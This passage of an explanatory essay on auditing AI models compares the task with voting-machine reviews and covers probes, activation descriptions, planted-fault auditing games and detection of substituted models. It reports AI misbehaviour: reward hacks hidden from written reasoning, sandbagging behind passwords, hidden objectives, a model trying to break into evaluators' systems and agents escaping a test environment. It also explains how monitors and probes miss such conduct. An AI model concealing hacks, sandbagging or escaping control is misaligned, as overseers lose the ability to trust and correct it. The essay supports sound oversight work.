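More realistic tests would also help, as parallel testing does in elections. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI proposed taking a real conversation, removing the last answer and having the model under test write a new one. Li and colleagues found that this did not remove all traces of the original model. Conversations that began with one of Anthropic's models still looked more like real use than the others, even after the researchers replaced several messages. Outside auditors would also have trouble getting real conversations, because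 the company has most of the conversations with its product and has good privacy reasons not to share them.

### When the reasoning leaves things out

A model's written reasoning is useful to an auditor only if it reflects what the model is doing. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends monitoring this reasoning for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but warns that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed and that developers' choices could make monitoring less useful.

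Google reported an example in October 2026. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for reward hacks, which are shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task as intended, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. During the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less common in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

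If the signs of hacking rose in line with the hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. The model would have mentioned about 89 of the 100 in its reasoning, and about 80 of the 126. An auditor who relied on that reasoning would have reported a 10% drop in hacking when it had actually risen.

In a similar run without the penalty on the reasoning, the model mentioned its hacks about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. Google cited the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

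The voting reviewers had a similar problem with programmers' comments. When Sequoia's software did not do what its comments described, Blaze and colleagues could see the mismatch because the code was next to the comments. An auditor reading a model's reasoning has no such code to compare it with and can only check it against the model's answers and actions, as Google did when it looked for signs of hacking in the solutions.

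A model's reasoning also differs from a source code comment because it can affect the result. A computer ignores comments when it runs a program, but a model uses its earlier reasoning to produce the next words. When researchers edited o3's reasoning, its behaviour changed. An auditor should therefore take the reasoning seriously as evidence, though it may be incomplete.

### What outsiders can establish

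Outside tests provide the strongest evidence when they find a failure. If the coding assistant deletes one file without permission, the claim that it never does so is false, even if the auditor knows little about the model's weights. UK AISI once accidentally set up a cybersecurity test that was impossible to solve. The model under test wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. It did no damage, but the attempt disproved any claim that the model would never try to do this.

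Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave badly because it has detected that it is in a simulation where its actions have no consequences. A failure in an obviously artificial test might not happen with real users, so the auditor should try to reproduce it in a realistic test.

Outside testing also lets many people take part. Once a product is on sale, a doctor can test its medical advice and a Thai speaker can try it in Thai, without a secure room or a contract with the company. The MIT group's study of the Voatz app, which Trail of Bits largely confirmed from the source code, shows how much outsiders can find. The drawback for AI models is that people who can test only the public product find its faults after it has gone on sale.

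Finally, outsiders who test a finished product test it with its real safeguards. Sequoia could complain that California's red teams had attacked its machines without a real county's protections. An AI company cannot easily make the same complaint when an auditor gets a dangerous answer from the product its customers use, because the filters and standing instructions were in place.

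## Audits with access to a model's weights

An outsider who tests a coding assistant can give it tasks and check which files it deletes. An auditor with access to the weights can also record and change the model's activations while it works, train the model further, or calculate which input would make a deletion more likely. These experiments can reveal faults that don't appear in ordinary answers, but they also miss faults and raise false alarms.

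### Four kinds of experiment

A probe is a small detector that works on a model's activations. To build one for lies, an auditor collects replies already labelled as honest or false, runs each through the model and records the activations at one layer. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a number and adds up the results:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

The a's are the activations. A computer adjusts the w's and b until most lies get high scores and most honest replies get low ones. The auditor can then use the probe to score new replies. The scores come without explanations, and they may reflect the wrong difference between the two sets of examples. If most of the lies were about chemistry, the probe might detect chemistry instead of lying.

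Other tools turn activations into text that an auditor can read. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe one that Anthropic used to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release. According to Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, nobody can directly check whether a description of an activation is correct, because nobody knows exactly what the activation means. The company therefore uses two further copies of the model. One writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to an accurate reconstruction.

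In one test, researchers gave Claude an arithmetic problem and a tool rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Claude answered 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had relied on an answer it worked out in advance. A second method, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an answer, supported this. An auditor who saw only the conversation would have known that Claude ignored the tool's result, but would have had to guess why.

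The descriptions often contain false details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than specifics, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. The researchers could check claims about the text the model was reading by comparing them with that text, but they had no way to check claims about what the model believed or intended.

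An auditor can test whether a pattern inside the model affects its answers by steering, which means adding a chosen set of numbers to the activations and comparing the answers with and without the change. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude for a random odd number but included a scoring formula that rewarded even ones. Claude nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one activation, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. Claude became much more likely to give an odd number. An outside auditor could have learned part of this by deleting the formula from the prompt, because Claude always gave an odd number without it.

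Steering does not always work. When the researchers tried to make Claude end a couplet with "mouse" instead of "rabbit", they succeeded about half the time, and some of the new lines made little sense. A failed attempt may mean that the pattern does not matter, or that the auditor changed the wrong layer.

Fine-tuning can bring out a hidden ability, as it can in a grey-box audit, but the auditor may be unable to tell whether the model already had the ability or learned it from the new examples.

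The auditor can also use gradients to search for inputs that make the model fail. Training uses gradients to adjust the weights, but here the auditor uses them to adjust the input. For the coding assistant, the auditor might add 20 arbitrary tokens to a harmless request, calculate which replacement token would most increase the probability of a delete command, make the swap, and repeat. Tlaie and Farrell add that gradients can help find hidden triggers and show which parts of an input most affect a decision.

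A gradient search may produce gibberish that no user would type. It can also stall, because gradients show only the effect of small changes, and there may be no sign of progress toward a secret password until every character is right.

### What each step of access adds

In 2024 Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access is insufficient for rigorous audits, and Tlaie and Farrell agreed a year later. They reasoned that a model can behave differently in each product that uses it, and that outside tests cannot cover everything it might produce. An auditor who examines the internals might find a dangerous ability regardless of how the company plans to use the model. They argued for deeper access in general but did not establish how much each increase in access would improve a particular audit.

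In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured this for three audit tasks. They varied how far into the model the auditor could see, how many queries the auditor could make, and how large a probe the auditor could train. At the lowest level of access, the auditor saw only the model's output. The next level added the raw score or token probabilities behind the output, and further levels added the activations of hidden layers (those between input and output), starting with the layer nearest the output. They ran each combination 64 times with different random choices.

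The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. If a lending model approves 60% of men and 50% of women, the gap is 10 percentage points. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small models with gaps of different sizes and allowed between 4 and 100 queries per estimate. With a reasonably large probe, more queries cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points, while access to the model's internals cut it by only 1 to 3. An auditor with enough outputs needs little else to estimate a fairness gap, because the gap is calculated from the model's outputs.

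The second task was to catch a developer who cheats. The auditor sends a query, and the developer returns the model's response to a different input, chosen to look plausible but give the opposite answer. Goyal and colleagues measured success by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen manipulated response higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Suppose two manipulated responses score 0.9 and 0.6, and two honest ones score 0.7 and 0.2. The manipulated response scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

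When the auditor saw only predictions, the AUROC stayed at about 0.50 regardless of the number of queries, because a yes or no does not reveal which input produced it. On average, access to the raw score added 0.08, and access to the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added another 0.05, probably because it keeps traces of the input that later layers lose. With all of this access, the average AUROC was about 0.69, which is far from reliable, though that average includes auditors with very few queries.

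The third task was to detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion weights each. The researchers used transcripts in which a user asked whether a statement was true and the model had been instructed either to answer truthfully or to deceive. They counted a reply as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answered correctly. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instructions.

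| Access | AUROC with 100 transcripts | AUROC with 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

An auditor with 100 transcripts and access to one hidden layer did slightly better than one with 3,000 transcripts and no access to hidden layers. On average, each further layer added 0.01 or less. Full access added 0.21 for Mistral, whose lies were hard to detect from the text alone, but only 0.08 for Gemma.

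Even a detector with a high AUROC can raise many false alarms if lies are rare. Suppose it catches 90% of lies and wrongly flags 5% of honest replies. Among 100,000 replies that include 100 lies, it would flag 90 lies and 4,995 honest replies, so fewer than one flag in 50 would be correct.

The probes did much worse on kinds of lies that were not in their training examples. With full access and the most data, their average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. The new lies included denying knowledge to a user who had stated a harmful purpose, claiming the opposite of an earlier self-description in a game, and choosing a different answer under pressure than in neutral conditions. On these lies, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing, and access to hidden layers gave slightly worse results than access to token probabilities alone.

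Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had partly learned to detect traces that the instruction to lie left in the activations. More access and more data may have tied the probes more closely to that one situation. A real auditor will rarely have labelled examples of the specific lie a model might tell, so 0.67 is probably a better estimate of performance in practice than 0.99.

The fairness and cheating results also call for caution, because those tests used tiny models with five inputs each, far simpler than a chatbot. Different methods might achieve more with the same access. But the study shows that how much access an auditor needs depends on the task, even for tasks as similar as catching a dishonest developer and catching a dishonest model.

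### Games with a planted fault

Researchers can measure how well auditors do by planting a fault in a model and asking teams to find it. Marks and colleagues did this in 2025. They trained a model on made-up documents about 52 biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

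*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams investigated the model without knowing about its hidden objective, and three found it. Those three had the weights and the training data, while the fourth had only API access. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, attributes the success largely to the training data. This comparison cannot show how much the weights helped, because the fourth team had neither the weights nor the training data.

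In May 2026 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the model to an AI agent and varied the agent's tools. Using only conversation with the model and text descriptions of its activations, the agent could find the hidden objective without any training data. For example, it got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then found descriptions that linked this to known biases in reward models. Sparse autoencoders, an older tool that breaks activations down into recurring features, revealed a feature for chocolate in recipes but not the connection to reward models.

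This is the best evidence so far that reading activations can replace access to training data. But Anthropic built both the tool and the test, and the researchers had changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model. The change was reasonable because the old rules undervalued such evidence, but it favoured the new tool. The results also depended on the layer. Descriptions of activations just before the middle of the model mentioned reward models, but those from two-thirds of the way through did not.

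Access to more of the training data did not always help the agent either. It did better with only the early training documents than with all the data, because when it had everything, it treated later training as the source of the fault and spent its time searching there.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a game at UK AISI that the auditors lost. Sandbagging means hiding an ability by doing badly on a test. One team prepared five models, two of which did badly on certain tests unless the question contained a password. The other three did not sandbag, but the team gave them odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

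In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours. They could read transcripts, try different prompts and run probes on the activations, but could not train the models. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly labelling all three honest models as sandbaggers. Their probes did point to deception in a sandbagger, but the odd habits also triggered the probes.

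In the second phase, the auditors had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question brought out the full ability of both sandbaggers. Some honest models improved too, and the auditors still classified only two of the five correctly.

Fine-tuning is therefore more useful for finding out how dangerous a model could be than whether it was hiding something. Even the first use may be harder in practice. Taylor and colleagues warn that the abilities of a password-locked model may be easier to bring out than those of a model that sandbags of its own accord. Their study also used only one team of auditors, so its scores are a poor guide to how another team would do.

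Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor so that they could repeat the game many times. They trained 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and not to admit it. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses about the hidden behaviour each time. When it could only hold ordinary conversations, one of its guesses was right in 35.5% of runs.

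The best tools were black-box tools that used a second model to write a wide range of prompts. One gave the target raw text to continue, outside the usual chat format, and raised the success rate to 58.0%. An ordinary chat window does not allow this, so an auditor would need an API that accepts raw text.

Tools that read or changed activations had mixed results. On the easiest group of models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained with explicit penalties for confessing, they lowered it by 3.5 to 4 percentage points. Steering the models towards honesty cut the overall success rate to 22.3%, because the steered models often confessed to faults they did not have and the agent followed these false leads.

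The agent also made poor use of good clues. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that just returned the expected answers. The sparse autoencoder showed features related to competitive programming, but the agent responded with generic questions about puzzles and code. A better investigator might have learned more from the same tool, and Sheshadri and colleagues write that more capable agents may need less help to use their tools well. They also warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than faults that arise by accident.

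Evidence since 2024 supports giving auditors deeper access to find some faults. In the study by Goyal and colleagues, no number of yes-or-no predictions would have exposed the cheating developer. But the results of Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that auditors with more access don't always find more. For many hidden behaviours, an API that allows unusual kinds of prompt may help an auditor more than access to the activations.

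### Running a model and reading a program

The comparison between weights and source code is an inference, and the two help auditors in almost opposite ways. Blaze and colleagues could read Sequoia's program but could rarely run it. An auditor with a model's weights can run the model thousands of times, and can alter it and undo the change. Reading the weights would reveal almost nothing about the model's behaviour, and at one weight a second, a 70-billion-weight model would take about 2,200 years to read.

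With source code, a reviewer can often trace a fault to its cause, as the Sarasota County team did when it followed an unexplained error message through the voting machine's program. AI researchers can sometimes do something similar with a model's activations. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English questions in Russian or another language. Descriptions of the model's activations suggested that it was persistently representing the user as a native Russian speaker well before it produced any Russian. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect that some training examples paired translated questions with untranslated answers. They needed the training data to confirm this, and later found such examples there.

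Nobody can yet fully explain how a large model works. Doing so was long the main goal of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that this has proved difficult and that the team now concentrates on safety work that could be useful within 18 months. Nanda, Engels and colleagues described a similar change at Google DeepMind in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

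Tools that turn activations into text have worked better. Anthropic already uses them to monitor deployed models, though Lindsey writes that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The need for them is growing because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at reasoning this way than earlier Claude models, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

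Finding no problems is weaker evidence in a weight-level audit than in a code review. Reviewers of a voting system can say which parts they read, and with a program as small as Pvote they can read every line. Auditors of a model can list the experiments they ran, but they do not know what share of the model's possible behaviour those experiments covered.

Games with planted faults offer a partial substitute, because they show how often a method finds a fault that is there. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden fault, and that the auditor's tools find such faults 58% of the time and never raise a false alarm. After a clean audit, the chance of a hidden fault is still

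(0.2 × 0.42) ÷ (0.2 × 0.42 + 0.8), or about 10%.

At a success rate of 22%, the average across tools on AuditBench's hardest group of models, it would be about 16%. Nobody knows the success rate for faults that arise by accident in a frontier model, so an auditor cannot reliably quantify the evidence from a clean result. If the auditor finds a fault and can reproduce it in the model's behaviour, that finding does not depend on any of these assumptions.

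### Protecting the weights during an audit

Developers worry that deeper access will expose their models to theft and reveal trade secrets. Someone who copied the weights could run the model without the company's filters or train its safeguards away. Hurel and colleagues, whose project Google supported, list seven security risks of outside evaluations, including stolen login details, tampering with the model, accidental leaks and access that continues after the audit ends. They assess these risks separately for six kinds of access, from ordinary queries to the company's computing infrastructure, because a safeguard that suits one kind may be useless or excessive for another.

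Some of these risks exist even if auditors get only an API. Goyal and colleagues point out that outsiders have used APIs to work out properties of a model, extract some of its training data and train other models to copy its abilities. If a company already sells API access to the public, refusing access to activations protects it only from the additional risk, which depends on how it would provide that access.

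A company can provide this access through remote tools that do not release the weights. The auditor sends an experiment to the company's servers, which run it on the model and return the results. For a lie-detection test, the company could return only the probe's scores and keep the activations. Tlaie and Farrell recommend combining such arrangements with confidentiality agreements and secure enclaves, protected areas of a computer that other programs cannot read. The auditor's tests also need protection, because a company that saw them in advance could train its model to pass.

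Companies could reveal even less by giving auditors access to only one layer. In the lie-detection tests, the hidden layer nearest the output provided nearly all the benefit. But the layer nearest the input also helped expose the cheating developer, and Anthropic's agent needed descriptions from near the middle of the model. An auditor who must choose one layer in advance may pick the wrong one, so a remote tool that can query any layer would be safer than a fixed extract.

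An auditor with remote access depends on the company's servers to run the right experiment and return the real results. The cheating developer in the study by Goyal and colleagues exploited this kind of dependence. Faking activations consistently across many layers is harder than faking a single answer, but that helps only if the auditor looks for inconsistencies.

Auditors can also work on the company's premises. In a secure room like the one where California's reviewers read Sequoia's code, they could use the company's computers and take away only approved notes and results. In 2025, Tlaie and Farrell described on-site evaluation as the preferred format but not yet feasible. Some companies now host embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside the company for longer periods. Goyal and colleagues contrast these few evaluators, who get significant access, with the larger number of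 auditors who are more independent but see less.

The computing power an audit needs depends heavily on the method. The probes in the lie-detection tests were tiny compared with the models they examined, and an auditor could train one with little computing power once the company had supplied the activations. Anthropic's text descriptions require training two more models made from copies of the target, which for a frontier model would be beyond most auditors without the company's computers. Goyal and colleagues suggest that auditors and companies could bargain, with auditors accepting less access in exchange for more queries or computing power. That would work well for a fairness audit, but more queries or computing power made no difference to catching the cheating developer from predictions alone.

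Auditors can work on site without getting deep access. In 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent three researchers to OpenAI's offices for six days. Goyal and colleagues call this the only external investigation. The researchers had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved in the break-in.

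## Whether the version examined is the version in use

Blaze and colleagues, who read Sequoia's source code in 2007, did not check that it matched the software on California's voting machines, because that question was outside the review's scope. They had binaries for some of the software, but they could not compile the source code for comparison because they lacked the full build environment. The contract did not specify a version for the printer that showed voters their choices, and the team reviewed the one it received, 4.3. The findings therefore apply to a county's machines only if those machines ran the code that the team read.

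### From source code to voting machine

A compiler translates the source code into a binary, and a technician copies the binary to each machine. If someone compiles a different version or installs a different binary, an accurate review of the source code may not describe the software on the machine.

Officials can check the installed copy with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file. The common SHA-256 method turns a file of any size into 64 letters and digits. Changing one character in the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. If the certified binary and the copy on a machine have the same hash, the files are identical.

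Version numbers are less reliable than hashes. California certified version 4.6.4 of Diebold's touchscreen software, but Hoke and Kettyle found that the software was numbered 4.6.3.12 during laboratory testing and renumbered 4.6.4 after it passed. If a program contains its own version number, even this harmless renumbering changes its hash, so a laboratory has to hash the final file.

The hash also has to cover everything that runs. Diebold's central computer held two copies of one program, one in a digitally signed archive and one as loose files. Hoke and Kettyle pointed out that an attacker could alter the loose files and change a setting so that the computer ran them instead. Anyone who then checked the archive's signature would find nothing wrong. Officials also can't rely on a machine to report its own hash, since malicious software could display the right one. They need to read the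 machine's storage with a separate computer they trust.

A hash alone cannot show that a binary was compiled from particular source code, because the two are different files. Showing this requires a reproducible build, which produces an identical binary whenever anyone uses the same source code, tools and settings. Many ordinary builds are not reproducible for harmless reasons, such as a compiler that inserts the date. With a reproducible build and the full build environment, the Sequoia team could have compiled the code it had read and compared the hash of the result with that of the binary on a county's machine.

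### Thompson's corrupted compiler

Even a perfect match leaves the compiler unexamined. In 1984 Ken Thompson, who helped create the Unix operating system, explained in "Reflections on Trusting Trust" how a corrupted compiler could defeat a review of source code:

1. An attacker adds instructions to the compiler's source code. When the compiler translates the program that checks users' passwords, it now adds a secret password that always works.
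2. The attacker adds a second set of instructions. When the compiler translates a new version of itself, it puts both sets into the new binary.
3. The attacker compiles this source code once, installs the resulting compiler, and deletes both sets of instructions from the source code.

Even when the source code of a compiler and a password program is clean, a corrupted compiler binary can make every new copy of the password program accept a secret password. Recompiling the compiler from its clean source doesn't help, because the corrupted binary does the compiling. An attacker could use the same method to make a compiler change how a voting program counts votes.

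In *Fixing Federal E-Voting Standards*, Barr, Bishop and Gondree use Thompson's argument to show that nobody can verify that a system has no flaws, even with all the source code. A corrupted compiler can insert an attack that only an analysis of the binaries would reveal. A reproducible build is not enough, because everyone who uses the same corrupted compiler gets the same corrupted binary. Reviewers can make the attack much harder by rebuilding the compiler with an unrelated one, which the attacker would also have to corrupt.

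### Uncertified software in California

Diebold installed software in California that the state had never approved. In December 2003 the Secretary of State's auditors reported that all 17 counties using Diebold equipment had some uncertified software. Princeton CITP's *More E-Voting Follies* (2003) reproduces an account by Kim Alexander of the California Voter Foundation, who attended the meeting where the auditors presented this result.

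Diebold used unapproved software again in the March 2004 election. A company spokesman admitted this, saying, "We made changes to some base software to meet local and state need" (Los Angeles Times, *State Is Urged to Ban Vote Machine*). Four counties also used a Diebold touchscreen model that had no federal approval, about 15,000 machines in all. Secretary of State Kevin Shelley accused Diebold of falsely telling his staff that this approval was near (Los Angeles Times, *State Blocks Digital Voting*). That November, Diebold agreed to pay $2.6 million to settle the state's claims that it had misled officials about security and certification (Nextgov, *Calif. settles with Diebold*, 2004).

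The state had no test results for the unapproved software its voters were using. That does not prove the software miscounted votes. About a third of San Diego County's polling places opened late because a power-switch fault had drained the machines' batteries, but election officials in Kern and San Joaquin counties reported no trouble with their machines.

The problem continued after the settlement. In 2007 Diebold supplied a central computer for California's review and told the reviewers it had set the computer up exactly as it would for a county. Hoke and Kettyle compared the computer with the certified system and found an extra Diebold program, JResult Client, which displayed results on election night. The program was not listed on the state's certificate, which banned any unlisted Diebold software.

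Diebold had sent the federal laboratory Ciber a computer with JResult Client on it, but Ciber apparently never reviewed the program's source code. The computer that Diebold submitted to California for certification apparently did not have the program. The computer in the 2007 review also had an email program, no password rules, and no log of security events. Hoke and Kettyle did not establish which counties had the same setup, so they could not tell how many elections it had affected.

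### What an AI service consists of

A company can hash a model's weights just as an official can hash a voting program. The comparison is an inference, and it is limited because much of an AI product's behaviour depends on things outside the weights.

| Part of the service | Example of a change | Does the hash of the audited weights change? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The company trains the model further | Yes |
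| Precision | The company rounds the weights to make the model cheaper to run (quantization) | Yes |
| Standing instructions, or system prompt | The company tells a coding assistant to keep folders tidy | No |
| Filters | The company blocks fewer dangerous requests | No |
| Tools | The assistant gains the ability to delete files | No |
| Routing between models | Software sends easy questions to a cheaper model | No, but the auditor may never have tested the cheaper model |

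Suppose an auditor with access to a coding assistant's weights gives it 10,000 tasks, and it never deletes a file without permission. In these tests, the delete tool requires the user to confirm. The company then replaces it with a tool that doesn't require confirmation, and adds an instruction to keep folders tidy. A week later, the assistant deletes a customer's old drafts. The weights still have the same hash, and the auditor's results are still correct for the setup tested, but customers no longer use that setup.

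Standing instructions alone can change a model's answers a great deal. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for detecting providers that secretly substitute another model. The test flagged one provider of the open model Qwen3.8-27B, which openly added its own standing instructions, in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. If the provider was running the model it advertised, its instructions had changed the answers enough to make them look like another model's.

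Sometimes a developer releases different weights from the ones that were tested. In 2025, Meta submitted one version of its Llama 4 model to a public ranking and released another. Anyone who chose the released model because of the ranking was relying on a test of a different version.

### Detecting a substitute from outside

Many companies sell access to models that they did not build, and a provider can save money by answering with a cheaper model than the one it advertises. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a way to check. The auditor sends the same prompts to the provider and to a trusted copy of the model, then counts the positions at which pairs of answers have the same token:

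distance = A + B − 2C

The distance is A + B − 2C, where A is the average number of matches between two answers from the trusted copy, B is the average between two from the provider, and C is the average between one from each. If both are running the same model in the same way, the three averages are about equal and the distance is close to zero. If A is 12, B is 14 and C is 9, the distance is 8. To check whether this could be chance, the auditor can mix all the answers, divide them at random into two groups, and recalculate the distance, repeating this many times. If fewer than 5% of these random splits give a distance of 8 or more, the test flags the provider.

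The test typically detected 77% of the changes that Gao and colleagues made to models, such as quantization, using about 10 answers to each of 25 prompts. In the summer of 2024, they ran it on 31 commercial versions of Llama models for less than $1 each, and it flagged 11. With a 5% false alarm rate, chance would explain only one or two of these. Some of the flagged versions differed more from the original than a completely different model would have. The test cannot distinguish a deliberate substitution from a mistake in the provider's settings.

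A dishonest provider can defeat this test by substituting only some of the answers. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that when a quantized model supplied 20% of the answers, the test did no better than chance. They also tried other methods that use only the model's text:

- **Asking the model its name:** A standing instruction to claim to be Llama fooled most attempts, and models rarely knew their own size.
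- **Training a program to recognise a model's style:** This works well for models from different companies, but it was right only about half the time, no better than guessing, when it had to tell a model from its quantized version.
- **Comparing benchmark scores:** Quantized models scored about the same as the originals. A provider could also recognise benchmark questions and send only those to the real model, much as malicious voting software could behave correctly during a test.

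Cai and colleagues got a much stronger signal from token probabilities, but many providers do not reveal them, and the auditor needs a copy of the model for comparison. Small differences in hardware and software also change the probabilities slightly.

The test by Mei and colleagues is better at catching providers that substitute only some answers. It sends ordinary prompts once each, so a provider has less chance of recognising an audit. The auditor runs the advertised model on a separate computer and measures how surprising each of the provider's answers would be if that model had written it. A token's surprise is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives it. The score for an answer is

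z = (total surprise − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation

Honest providers use different settings, such as temperature, which shift all the scores together. The test first finds the temperature that brings the scores closest to zero overall, then counts the answers that still score above 3. For long answers from Qwen3.8-27B, it flags a provider if more than five of 200 answers still score above 3.

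Mei and colleagues tried the test on 26 honest services, and its false alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each. When a provider used a substitute model for 10% of 200 answers, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of models and settings. Each audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took a few minutes on a powerful chip. But in one setting the substitute was the previous version of the same model, and the test detected it at most 7% of the time, even when the older version supplied a quarter of the answers.

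These tests have found problems with services that researchers use. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 unofficial resellers of models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, whose services appeared in 187 academic papers. They tested 24 models from three of the resellers, and 11 failed a fingerprint test, which compares a model's answers to special questions with those of known models. Google's official Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of a set of medical questions correctly, while the version from each of the three resellers answered about 37% correctly.

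Zhang and colleagues caution that a fingerprint supports but does not prove a claim about which model answered, and that a lower score does not show its cause. Passing the test also does not show what a reseller will do the following week. A safety researcher who uses a reseller's service may be publishing results about the wrong model.

Mei's test is hard to use on a closed model because it needs the advertised model's weights. Gao's test needs only sample answers, and Gao and colleagues suggest using a service's earlier answers to check whether it has changed. An auditor could therefore save answers from the audited version and later compare them with the public product's answers. Both sets would have to come from the same prompts and settings. A difference would show only that something had changed, not that the product had become less safe.

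### What a company can prove about its model

A company can publish a hash of its weights without revealing the weights. If the auditor calculates the hash during the audit, the company cannot later pass off different weights as the audited ones. But the hash does not show which weights answered a customer's question.

The company could also keep a signed record of each answer, with the time and the hashes of the weights, standing instructions, filters and tools. A digital signature proves who made a record and that nobody has changed it since, but a company could sign a false record. Signed records would still be useful after an accident, because investigators could compare them with other evidence and the company could not rewrite them undetected.

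Secure hardware gives stronger evidence. It runs the model in a trusted execution environment, which even the computer's owner cannot secretly alter. The hardware hashes the software and weights it loads and signs the hashes with a key from the manufacturer. The customer's computer checks the signature and compares the hashes with those from the audit. Cai and colleagues found that running a model this way reduced a busy server's token output by about 3% and made users wait 16% longer for the first token. They tested a small model on a single chip, so the slowdown may differ for a frontier model.

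Secure hardware proves only what happened inside the enclave. If the filters or the routing software run elsewhere, the company can change them without affecting the result. It could also send some customers to an ordinary server unless their computers require a fresh signature. Customers have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and someone has to examine the software that runs the model. Cai and colleagues argue that this software should be open source. Even then, the hardware would prove only that the company was using the audited model, not that the model was safe.

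### When to examine a product again

Certification slowed repairs to voting machines, because changing one component could mean retesting the entire system. *Fixing Federal E-Voting Standards* reports researchers' complaint that certification discouraged gradual improvement by focusing on whether a system passed and not on how the vendor could make it better. Repaired software for Georgia's ballot-marking devices was not certified until nine months after the flaws became public.

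Delays also had causes other than certification. In the 2008 election, an old version of GEMS, Diebold's central program, lost 197 votes in one California precinct. Route Fifty's *Flaw in vote-tallying software silently deletes votes* (2009) reports that the company had known about the flaw since 2004 and had fixed it in later versions, but had not fully informed those still using the old one. Retesting also had a purpose, since Florida's reviewers found that many of Diebold's repairs had introduced new flaws.

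An AI company that had to repeat a full audit after every change would rarely have a valid one. Even the lowest access level proposed by Charnock and colleagues allows at least 20 business days for an audit, and a company can rewrite its standing instructions in an afternoon. Brundage and colleagues warn that parts of an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that a finding lapse automatically when those conditions are no longer met.

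Brundage and colleagues would match the type of check to how quickly the thing being checked changes. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters, such as how a company makes safety decisions, in depth at regular intervals. A major release or a serious incident would trigger a new review, and automated tests would check for changes in the API's behaviour and settings. Automated tests need a very low false alarm rate to be practical. A weekly test with a 5% false alarm rate would give two or three false alarms a year for every product tested.

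For the coding assistant, the finding about deleted files depends on the model's weights, the standing instructions and the confirmation step in the delete tool. The auditor should therefore reopen that part of the audit if the company trains the model further, adds a tool that can change files, or routes some requests to a model the auditor has not tested, but not if it only changes the colour scheme. If the company rewrites an instruction about the assistant's tone, it may be enough to rerun the file tests automatically and have a person look at any new failures.

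Urgent security repairs should usually be released first and examined afterwards. A company can quickly reverse a bad update to an online service, whereas a county would find it much harder to reverse one on thousands of voting machines just before an election. But a company cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded, so a new version of an open model needs to be audited before release.

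The company should not be the only judge of which changes are minor. Diebold decided for itself what to install in California, and the state found out from an audit. An AI company could give its auditor a complete log of changes to the weights, instructions, filters, tools and routing, and let the auditor decide which findings to retest.

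## Standards, payment and accreditation for AI auditors

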